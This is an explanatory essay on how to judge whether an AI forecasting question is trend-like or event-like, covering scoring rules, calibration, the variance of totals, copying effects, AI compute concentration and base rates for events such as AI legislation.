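# How to Tell Whether an AI Forecasting Question Is Trend-Like or Event-Like

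## What is the difference between a trend-like and an event-like question?

A forecasting question asks about the future and comes with a date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Research groups put such questions to panels of people to turn opinions about artificial intelligence into claims that someone can later check. One such panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Sixty superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also take part.

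In 2025 LEAP asked its members what share of ride-hailing trips in the United States self-driving cars would provide in 2030. The median expert answered 20%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported after the panel's first three rounds of questions. LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The median expert again answered about 20%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The first figure is a share of trips, the middle of the range of shares the expert thought possible, while the second is the probability that an event will happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with the superforecaster Dan Mayland,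 the interviewer moves from the cars to the mathematics and says this seems "a very different kind of question".

The driverless share builds up from many separate rides, and people have been counting them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* cites state figures of 3,576 trips in the city in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, a doubling about every five months. No similar curve leads up to a mathematical proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which had gone unproved for 167 years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations specializing in computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next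 day.

A question is trend-like if its answer depends mainly on a quantity with many causes and a usable record, and event-like if its answer depends mainly on one or a few particular decisions, discoveries or accidents. Forecasters can't tell directly which kind a question is, so they need markers, observable features that are supposed to show the kind. There are four candidate markers. A question should be trend-like if its outcome has many independent contributors, or if it has a base rate (a frequency in comparable past cases) or a long time series (repeated measurements of one quantity). It leans toward event-like if a single decision or accident could flip the answer, or if the answer depends on a sharp threshold, as when a bill needs sixty votes and has fifty-nine.

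A question's grammatical form does not determine whether it is trend-like or event-like. Whether AI will use more than 3% of US electricity in 2030 is a yes-or-no question, but the answer depends on a quantity that accumulates across many data centers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a question on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The answer is a date, which is a number, but it may depend on one government's choice. Some questions have features of both kinds. LEAP asked what percentage of the sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered, and several panelists noted that one or two blockbusters could dominate the total.

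LEAP's members also used different kinds of evidence for the two questions. On AI's share of electricity use, many started from consultancies' published projections and then argued over efficiency gains and the difficulty of building data centers. On the Millennium problems, the more confident panelists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution was close, and many of the doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The experts' forecasts for 2040 differed widely, with a quarter giving a probability of at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

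### Probabilities, rules and scores

A probability forecast states how likely each possible answer is. One number is enough for a yes-or-no question, but a forecast of a quantity has to describe a range of values. LEAP does this by collecting the forecaster's 25th percentile, median, and 75th percentile. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true value will be below the 25th percentile.

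The resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as the answer. Mayland starts with them, looking for details he calls "almost legalistic". For the question about driverless cars, he checked whether the industry body that defines "Level 4" autonomy was likely to redefine it before 2030.

Next a forecaster usually looks for a base rate, which requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. For example, counting from the start of the prize gives one Millennium problem solved in 25 years. That arithmetic is correct, but Mayland objected that the problems were on average about a century old when he looked at them, and counting from their origin, which is also arithmetically correct, makes the rate roughly four times lower.

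Once the answer is known, a common way to grade a probability is the Brier score. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. More extreme forecasts score better when they are right and much worse when they are wrong. For example, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the event does not happen and 0.96 if it does.

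You can learn little about a forecaster from a single score, because events given a 20% chance should sometimes happen. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many questions, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 20% chance each, there is about an 11% chance that none of them will happen (0.8 to the tenth power). With a hundred such events, the expected number that happen is 20 and the standard deviation is 4, so a count of 40 would be strong evidence of poor calibration. For quantities, the equivalent check is whether about half of the outcomes fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. For example, one who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain will be well calibrated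 but of little help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

### Two meanings of "forecastable"

People use the word "forecastable" in two ways, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion about AI forecasts. An outcome can be forecastable because it is nearly certain, or because its probability can be estimated well, even if the outcome itself is very uncertain. In *Why are some things easier to forecast than others*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman uses the first sense when he contrasts tomorrow's sunrise, which anyone can forecast very precisely, with tomorrow's lottery numbers, which nobody can. In the second sense, the lottery is highly forecastable, because its rules determine the odds of every ticket. Similarly, nobody can reliably call the next toss of a fair coin, but 50% is the best probability anyone can give for heads.

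The Brier score separates the two. Let q be the true probability of an event and p the forecast. The event happens with probability q and scores (p − 1)²; it fails to happen with probability 1 − q and scores p². The average score is therefore

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term, q(1 − q), depends only on the event, so no forecaster can remove it. It is practically zero for the sunrise and 0.25 for the coin, the largest value it can take. The first term is the forecaster's own error. A person who always forecasts a 90% chance of heads adds 0.16 to the coin's 0.25 and averages 0.41. The average is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best under this score by reporting their honest estimate of q.

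This matters when comparing the two kinds of question. Suppose an event-like question has a true probability of 2%, as many questions about rare disasters or sudden laws do. A forecaster who says 2% will average a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than anyone can expect on a coin toss. The score is low because the event is rare, and it reflects hardly any skill. Event-like questions are hard mainly in the second sense, because the true probability, q, is hard to find. We can infer q for a coin from its symmetry, but an unsolved problem in mathematics has no such symmetry, and experts who disagree as widely as LEAP's did over 2040 cannot all be close to q.

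### Clouds, clocks and gases

In a 1965 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper drew a related distinction between clocks and clouds. Clocks are orderly systems that we can understand by taking them apart. Cloud-like systems, such as a gas, are "highly irregular, disorderly, and more or less unpredictable", as Lehrer quotes Popper in *Clouds not clocks*. Popper presented the two as ends of a scale, with most things somewhere between, and it makes sense to treat "trend-like" and "event-like" the same way.

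Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, used a gas to make the opposite point. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but we can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very well. Kurzweil argued that, similarly, the fate of a particular company or project is unpredictable but the overall growth of computing power is predictable. Both uses of the gas are correct, because one concerns where a single molecule goes and the other concerns the pressure in the tank. Much of the case for trend-like forecasting rests on Kurzweil's version.

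But the comparison treats a trend as if it were a law, a confusion Popper had already identified in people who claim to foresee the course of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, a law is universal and supports conditional predictions that if X happens, Y will follow. A trend describes what has happened in a particular stretch of history, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses outright because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, but human society is none of these. A gas in a sealed tank obeys a law, whereas the growth of computing power is a trend in Popper's sense because it depends on investment and engineering that could slacken. In Mayland's ride-hailing forecast, six yearly doublings of the 0.27% share at the end of 2024 give the 17.3% he settled on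 for 2030, and a single year without growth would cut that to 8.6%.

Popper's other argument is that no one can scientifically predict what they will only later come to know, because predicting the content of a discovery amounts to making it. Since new knowledge shapes history, he concluded that the future course of history cannot be predicted scientifically. The premise seems right, but the conclusion is too strong for forecasters' purposes. Nobody in 2025 could have written down the proof that Alpöge and Claude found, but LEAP's panelists still put a probability on some proof arriving by a given date. Popper's argument does rule out deriving that probability from a theory of how the discovery will go.

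### What makes a quantity predictable

Hyndman, who edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* for over a decade, takes a more practical approach, and his list of conditions for easy forecasting has grown over time. Hyndman (2011), in *Forecasting*, named two: how well we understand the factors behind an outcome, and how much unexplained variability remains. The post on sunrises and lotteries lists three: our understanding of the causes, the amount of data, and the effect of the forecast on the outcome. By 2021 there were five, which SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* records from a podcast. These five only partly match the four markers.

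| Hyndman's condition | Nearest marker |
|---|---|
| We understand what makes the quantity vary | None |
| Plenty of data are available | A base rate or a long time series |
| The forecast cannot affect the outcome | None |
| The future is similar to the past | A long time series, provided that it continues |
| There is little unexplained variation | Many independent contributors, and no single decision that flips the answer |

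The table has no counterpart to the threshold marker. Hyndman is concerned with how predictable a quantity is, and a question writer adds the threshold afterwards.

The four markers come from separate literatures. The reasoning about independent contributors is ordinary statistics, the use of base rates owes much to the psychology of judgment, and historians have long been concerned with pivotal decisions. Other writers' lists partly overlap with these markers. In *Forecasters*, niplav (2024) holds that human judgment works best for forecasting when feedback is fast, data or good reference classes exist, and historical trends are continuous. The hard cases niplav lists include long horizons, very rare events and situations without precedent.

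The first addition in Hyndman's list is causal understanding. Electricity demand is easy to forecast partly because analysts know it depends mostly on temperature, and less on holidays and the economy. Causal understanding can even replace data. For example, we can work out the odds for dice without any past rolls. It can also help a forecaster recognize when to distrust a curve. Mayland forecast a driverless share of 2.2% for 2027, against an expert median of 7.3%, and thought the difference came from giving more weight to regulation and the physical work of expanding city by city.

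Exchange rates show why the markers need the other addition. Many traders contribute to a rate, and the record is long and detailed, so at least two of the markers point to a trend. Yet Hyndman compares guessing whether a rate will rise or fall tomorrow to calling a coin toss. The causes are poorly understood, and a believable forecast of a rise leads people to pay more immediately, so the rate rises right away instead of later. Packt's *What can we forecast*, an extract from a forecasting textbook, makes the same point about share prices. A forecaster may still be able to predict how widely an exchange rate will swing over a month, but not whether it will rise or fall.

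### When the forecast changes the outcome

When people believe a forecast, their response can make it come true, as with the exchange rate, or make it fail. SAS gives the example of a company that forecasts low demand, increases its marketing in response and sells more than it expected.

When publishing a forecast changes the chance of an event, an accurate forecast has to match the chance that results from publishing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI accident is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each ten points of published probability prompt precautions that lower the chance by five points. If p is the published forecast, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 30% and will look alarmist. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If a higher forecast instead makes the event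 more likely, more than one forecast may be accurate. For example, depositors can stay home if a 5% chance of a bank run is widely believed, but all rush to withdraw their money if the believed chance is 90%.

How much a forecast affects its own outcome depends on who reads it and what they can do about it. A published estimate of the driverless share in 2030 is unlikely to change many people's choice of taxi, but a forecast that a government will restrict an AI model may reach the officials who are deciding, and LEAP's organizers want decision-makers to use its forecasts. Event-like questions that depend on one person's or one office's choice therefore seem more likely to be affected, although a forecast can also influence a trend-like quantity such as electricity use if utilities build to meet it.

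Human extinction is the extreme case, and niplav uses it to show that forecasters are part of the world they forecast. No one would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly, so scores and prizes give forecasters no reason to state a high probability, even if they believe extinction is likely.

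## How many independent contributors drive the outcome?

Kurzweil's gas has a steady pressure because so many molecules strike the walls of the tank that the fast ones make up for the slow ones. The same reasoning suggests that a question with many independent contributors should be trend-like. When many people, firms or machines each independently add a little to a total, most of their surprises cancel out, so the total is much easier to forecast than any single contributor. This can fail if a few contributors are so large that nothing offsets their surprises, or if all the contributors surprise the forecaster in the same direction at once.

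### The variance of a total

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's growth for every contributor to a total. Let Xᵢ be the amount by which contributor i beats or misses its forecast, and let wᵢ be its share of the total, so that the shares sum to 1. The forecast for the total then misses by the weighted average w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … and so on. To keep the algebra short, assume that every contributor's miss has the same standard deviation, σ, and that every pair of misses has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

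variance of the total = σ² Σwᵢ² + ρσ² Σwᵢwⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different contributors, in both orders. Write H for the sum of squared shares, Σwᵢ², which economists know as the Herfindahl index. The shares sum to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1. That square consists of H plus all the cross products wᵢwⱼ, so the cross products must come to 1 − H. Therefore

variance of the total = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

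and the square root of this is the forecast spread.

If there are N equal contributors, each has a share of 1/N, so H = N × (1/N)² = 1/N, and 1/H = N. When the shares are unequal, 1/H is the effective number of contributors, meaning the number of equal contributors that would give the same H. The table applies the formula to contributors that each have a σ of 20%.

| Contributors | H | Effective number | Spread if ρ = 0 | Spread if ρ = 0.3 |
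|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal | 0.01 | 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| 10 equal | 0.10 | 10 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 4 with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 11.0% | 14.3% |

With a hundred equal and independent contributors, the total has a tenth of the relative spread of any one of them. The four unequal contributors reduce the spread much less, because the largest accounts for more than half of H (0.16 out of 0.30).

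Correlation increases the spread most for the large group. At ρ = 0.3, the spread of the hundred rises from 2% to 11%. Adding more contributors would hardly help, because as H approaches zero the variance falls only to ρσ², which here means a spread of 11.0%. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, raises the spread to 4.9%. A forecaster who assumes independence when ρ is 0.3 will state a spread of 2%, and an ordinary miss will then look like an error of more than five standard deviations.

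The ρ in the formula is the correlation between forecasting errors, which can be much smaller than the correlation in behavior. Households in one city turn on their air conditioners on the same afternoons, so their electricity use moves together. But a forecaster with a good temperature forecast has already allowed for that, so the errors come only from what the weather doesn't explain. Errors can also be more correlated than behavior. A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI adoption is growing overall will be wrong about every company at once, even if the companies have nothing to do with each other.

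### When a few firms are very large

Economists long argued from this kind of cancelling that the troubles of single companies cannot explain why a national economy speeds up and slows down. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, quantified this argument before disputing it. Growth at a large American firm has a standard deviation of about 12% a year. In an economy of a million equal and independent firms, national output would vary by 12% divided by 1,000, or 0.012% a year. Actual fluctuations are around a hundred times larger, which is why economists usually look for causes that affect everyone, such as wars or inflation.

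Firms are far from equal, though. Their sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. Gabaix simulated a million such firms and found that the square root of H was typically 12%. That makes H about 0.014, so the million firms have an effective number of only about 70, and output varies by 1.4% a year. Going from a thousand firms to a million divides the spread by 32 if the firms are equal, but only by about 2 under Zipf's law.

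Contributors are less independent when the same shock can affect all of them. Gabaix points out that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the variance of its growth does not halve, because the new stores are exposed to the same company-wide shocks as the old ones. Similarly, a software fault or a lost permit can stop every driverless ride that one company provides in San Francisco, so a forecaster should count the operators as well as the rides.

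Unequal firm sizes could produce fluctuations of the right size, but so could a small correlation between firms. Gabaix found that growth rates among the 100 largest firms had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the measure, and concluded that most of what happens to a firm is particular to that firm. That is true of individual firms, but a correlation of 0.02 is enough to give the total a spread of 12% × √0.02 = 1.7%, about the size of the fluctuations that needed explaining. We therefore need direct evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

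Gabaix studied the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance in each year from 1951 to 2008. For each firm, Gabaix took the growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average growth of the 100 to remove what the firms had in common, and weighted the remainder by the firm's sales as a share of GDP. The sum of these weighted remainders, called the granular residual, should be unrelated to national growth if only economy-wide shocks matter. It accounted for about a third of the variation in the growth of output per person. The share was 35% when Gabaix included the two previous years' residuals, and 48% when Gabaix subtracted the average of each firm's industry instead of the average of all 100. A forecaster would have only past years' residuals, which accounted for 18.5% on their own.

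In 1970, a ten-week strike at General Motors contributed to a 31% fall in its sales, which had equaled 2.5% of GDP the year before. Gabaix estimates that the fall in sales directly took about half a percentage point off GDP growth, in a year when growth was three points below average. Allowing for knock-on effects, GM accounts for about half of the shortfall.

The method's weak point is that subtracting the average may not remove all of the economy's effect on a firm. If a giant carmaker such as GM suffers more than other firms in every recession, part of the recession stays in its number, and the economy's effect on GM looks like GM's effect on the economy. Gabaix tried controls for industry and firm size and got similar results, but still called the findings provisional. The estimate of one third could therefore be too high, though the arithmetic of unequal shares would still hold.

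### Contributors who copy each other

When people can see what others are choosing, they create the correlation themselves. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how much this matters on the Music Lab, a website the researchers had built. Its 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers assigned them at random to eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero. This let the researchers compare eight separate outcomes for the same songs and the same kind of listeners.

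Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The worlds also produced different hits, and a song's market share differed more, on average, between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly and then with them listed from most to least downloaded, which made the counts harder to ignore. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater the second time. Quality, measured by a song's success in the independent group, still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

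Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have helped a forecaster much, because both were essentially the same in every world. A forecaster could have predicted that downloads would concentrate on fewer songs, since this happened every time, but not which songs. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and press coverage. False information can have the same effect as true information. In the experiment behind *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 participants the songs with their true order of popularity reversed, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

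Copying can also make the size of an outcome, not just the winner, depend on a tiny detail. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 people are rioting.

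If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has only gone from 49.50 to 49.51. A pollster who interviewed everyone in both crowds would find almost no difference between them, and the large number of contributors would not help the pollster predict the outcome.

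*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) used simulations to show that this example depends on people obeying their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of rioters approaches and passes a person's threshold. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining in each round, so a gap of one person rarely holds up the riot for long. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. Randomness could also set off a crowd that would otherwise have waited forever for someone to go first, which Macy and Evtushenko suggest may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. So dependence does not always make an outcome hard to forecast. If almost any accident would set off a crowd, the outcome is fairly predictable,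 except perhaps for the timing.

The Pólya urn, a standard probability model, shows how copying can produce a stable share that nobody could have predicted. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same color. Listeners might similarly choose songs in proportion to their popularity so far. The probability of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds and a blue are equally likely, so the chance of exactly two reds in three draws is 3/12, or 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely.

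The red share still settles down. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another ball moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the share can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and before the first draw every value is equally likely, so its spread is 29 percentage points. The share of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a spread of only 1.6 points. The urn's spread is larger because its draws are correlated. Each draw has a σ of 50 points and any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, so the variance formula gives a spread of 50 × √(1/3) ≈ 29 points.

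Questions about the urn therefore start out event-like and become trend-like. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, a forecaster can expect a final share of about 70%, with a spread of 4.6 points. By 1,000 balls, the spread is down to 1.4 points. For a question about market share, the equivalent check is how many customers have already chosen a product. Balls never leave the urn, but customers can change their minds and new products arrive, so real markets settle less firmly.

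### How concentrated is AI?

The research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power used by the largest AI developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five |
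|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

The squared shares sum to 0.22, so the effective number of contributors is 4.5. If each lab had a standard deviation of 20% and the labs were independent, their total would have a standard deviation of 9.4%. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, which may have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, but using the top of that range only lowers the effective number to 4.1.

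A question about all the world's AI computing has more contributors. The five labs probably used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as recommending videos and advertisements. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about a quarter. Even if the other four owned equal amounts, the effective number of owners would be less than nine.

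There are also fewer independent contributors than labs, because the labs share suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and both have contracts with Amazon and Google. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a competitor. A chip shortage would hold back several labs at once. But when chips are scarce, one lab can get more because another gets less, which makes ρ negative and the total steadier than its parts.

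Something similar may be happening with revenue. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) track annualized revenue, which is recent sales extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew by a factor of 3.5 in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye use the combined figure because it leaves out the effect of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Three growth figures are weak evidence, but combined revenue has grown much more steadily than Anthropic's alone.

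The publication Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, estimates the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of that, so the effective number of sellers is at most about seven. These figures are approximate, partly because the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic records the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). By October, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. It was still $50 billion at the end of November, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). If a company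 with a fifth of the market falls 20% short, the whole market comes in 4% lower, unless competitors pick up the missing sales.

Use by individuals seems to be the opposite case. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, by Epoch AI's count. If each person's use had a σ of 100%, and the users were equal and independent, their total would have a spread of 0.003%, which is implausibly small. A correlation of only 0.01 between users raises the spread to 10%, and a price change, a popular new feature or the start of the school year could easily produce that much correlation. With so many contributors, H is practically zero, and nearly all of the spread comes from ρ.

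Total AI use is more trend-like than one lab's revenue, because people who switch from one company's chatbot to another's remain in the total. The number of ChatGPT users is in between, because about a billion people contribute to it but they all depend on one company.

Concentration can change before a question resolves. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their stock grows a third faster than everyone's combined stock. Within five years they would have about 80%. If they split it equally, the effective number of users worldwide would be at most about three, and a quantity that had looked widely spread would depend mainly on the plans of two companies.

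### Why a record behaves differently from an average

Many AI questions are about the best result anyone has achieved, such as the highest score on a benchmark. This is a maximum over a few labs, so the variance formula does not apply. Suppose five labs each release a model. If the leading lab's model scores ten points higher than expected, the average rises by two points but the record rises by ten. If the weakest lab's model fails, the average falls but the record does not change.

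Adding labs also steadies the maximum score much less than the average. Suppose the labs' scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five labs, the standard deviation is 4.5 points for the average and 6.7 for the maximum. With a hundred labs, it falls to 1.0 for the average but only to 4.3 for the maximum. The expected maximum also rises by about 13 points, although no lab has improved. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites both problems as reasons to study a high percentile of models' scores, around the 98th, instead of the best score.

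However, more attempts alone cannot explain the recent pace of AI records. If models were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, each of the first n would be equally likely to be the best so far, so the nth would set a record with probability 1/n. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) credits this result to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The expected number of records is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5 after 100 draws and 7.5 after 1,000. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If the distribution had not changed, it would take about 14 million models to expect 17 records. The distribution must have moved upward as labs gained computing power and better methods.

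The labs' dependence on each other probably helps keep the record rising. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and within months Google DeepMind held the record with a reasoning model of its own. When methods spread like this, progress doesn't depend on any particular lab. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line since then, by 14 points a year. The same dependence also makes the record sensitive to changes that affect the whole field. According to Epoch AI, the record began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results.

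The top score has therefore been much easier to forecast than its holder. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks. A question about the top score a year from now is fairly trend-like, while a question about which lab will have it is more like predicting which song will win in the Music Lab.

Records on single benchmarks are less regular. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds that nine kinds of record, including those for AI benchmarks, superconducting materials and Formula 1, tend to come in bursts separated by long gaps. The number of attempts between records follows a distribution with such a long tail that, in its idealized form, the mean is finite but the standard deviation is infinite. The average wait is therefore a poor guide to when the next record will come. An index that combines many benchmarks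 can smooth out these bursts, because bursts on different benchmarks need not coincide.

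## Is there a usable base rate?

A forecaster can use the share of earlier bills in Congress that passed as a first estimate of the probability that a new bill will pass. This base rate is available even though each bill either passes or fails, so there is no total in which the surprises of many contributors could cancel out.

### Counting past cases

Jacob Steinhardt (2021), in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, part of a university forecasting course, estimated the chance that Joe Biden would still be president on November 1, 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, so Steinhardt excluded the five terms that had ended sooner, which raised the figure to 49 of 53, or 92%. Actuarial tables gave a 78-year-old man a 5.1% chance of dying each year, which implied an 85% chance of surviving the term. The three estimates of the chance that Biden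 would leave early ranged from 8% to 16%. He stayed in office, but one result is not enough to tell which estimate was best.

A probability can be accurate without telling a forecaster what will happen in a particular case. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 19,315 measures introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, of which Congress completed 275, or 1.4%. A forecaster who gave each measure a 1.4% chance would have been calibrated but could not have told from that rate which measures would pass. The total completed is much easier to forecast, since it was between 275 and 365 in each of the eight Congresses from 2009 to 2024.

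The comparison with a lottery has limits. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, the forecaster Ryan Beck points out that if 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, 5% would be a sensible starting point for next year, but next year isn't a random draw from past years. The government decides whether to test, and its reasons may differ from last year's.

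### Events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, simple counting gives it a probability of zero, which is rarely believable. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. If an event happened in s of n past trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next one as

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If an event happened in s of n past trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that nobody has seen in ten years, s is 0 and n is 10, so its chance next year is 1/12, or about 8%. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials, one where the event happened and one where it didn't. The two starting balls in the Pólya urn have the same effect, so after s red draws out of n, the chance that the next ball is red is also exactly (s + 1)/(n + 2).

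The rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same unknown probability, and that every value of this probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. With no trials, it therefore gives 1/2. Steinhardt objects that this would have given George Washington a 50% chance of resigning, which seems far too high. A forecaster with a lower starting guess, 1/k, can use 1/(n + k) for an event that has never happened in n trials. For example, if the starting guess is 5%, k is 20, and ten years without the event give an estimate of 1/30, or 3.3%.

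The result also depends on when the count begins. For a kind of AI accident that has never happened, a count from 1956, when a workshop gave the field its name, covers 70 years without one. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of one in the next year. A count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 covers only four years, which gives 1/6, or 17%. The longer count has more data, but most of it comes from decades when AI could do little harm.

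### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In a passage that Beck quotes, the logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that anything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer past examples. Defining probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not remove the problem, because a forecaster must still decide which cases should shape the belief. One philosophical answer is that every probability is relative to a description. A bill then has one probability as a federal bill and another as an AI bill, and neither is its "true" one. That may settle the philosophical puzzle, but a forecaster who has to give one number must still choose between the descriptions.

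Three bills to regulate the most advanced AI models, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it. If Trahan reintroduces her bill in the next Congress, how likely is it to become law within that Congress's two years?

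| Reference class | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All measures in Congress, 2009–2024 | 2,539 of 113,248 | 2.2% |
| Federal AI bills, 2023–2024 | 0 of about 150 | 0.7% (Laplace's rule) |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 144 of 1,208 | 12% |

The top row is the sum of LegiScan's counts. The federal AI figure comes from the VCU Wilder School, a school of government in Virginia, and the state AI figure comes from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The highest rate is about 18 times the lowest.

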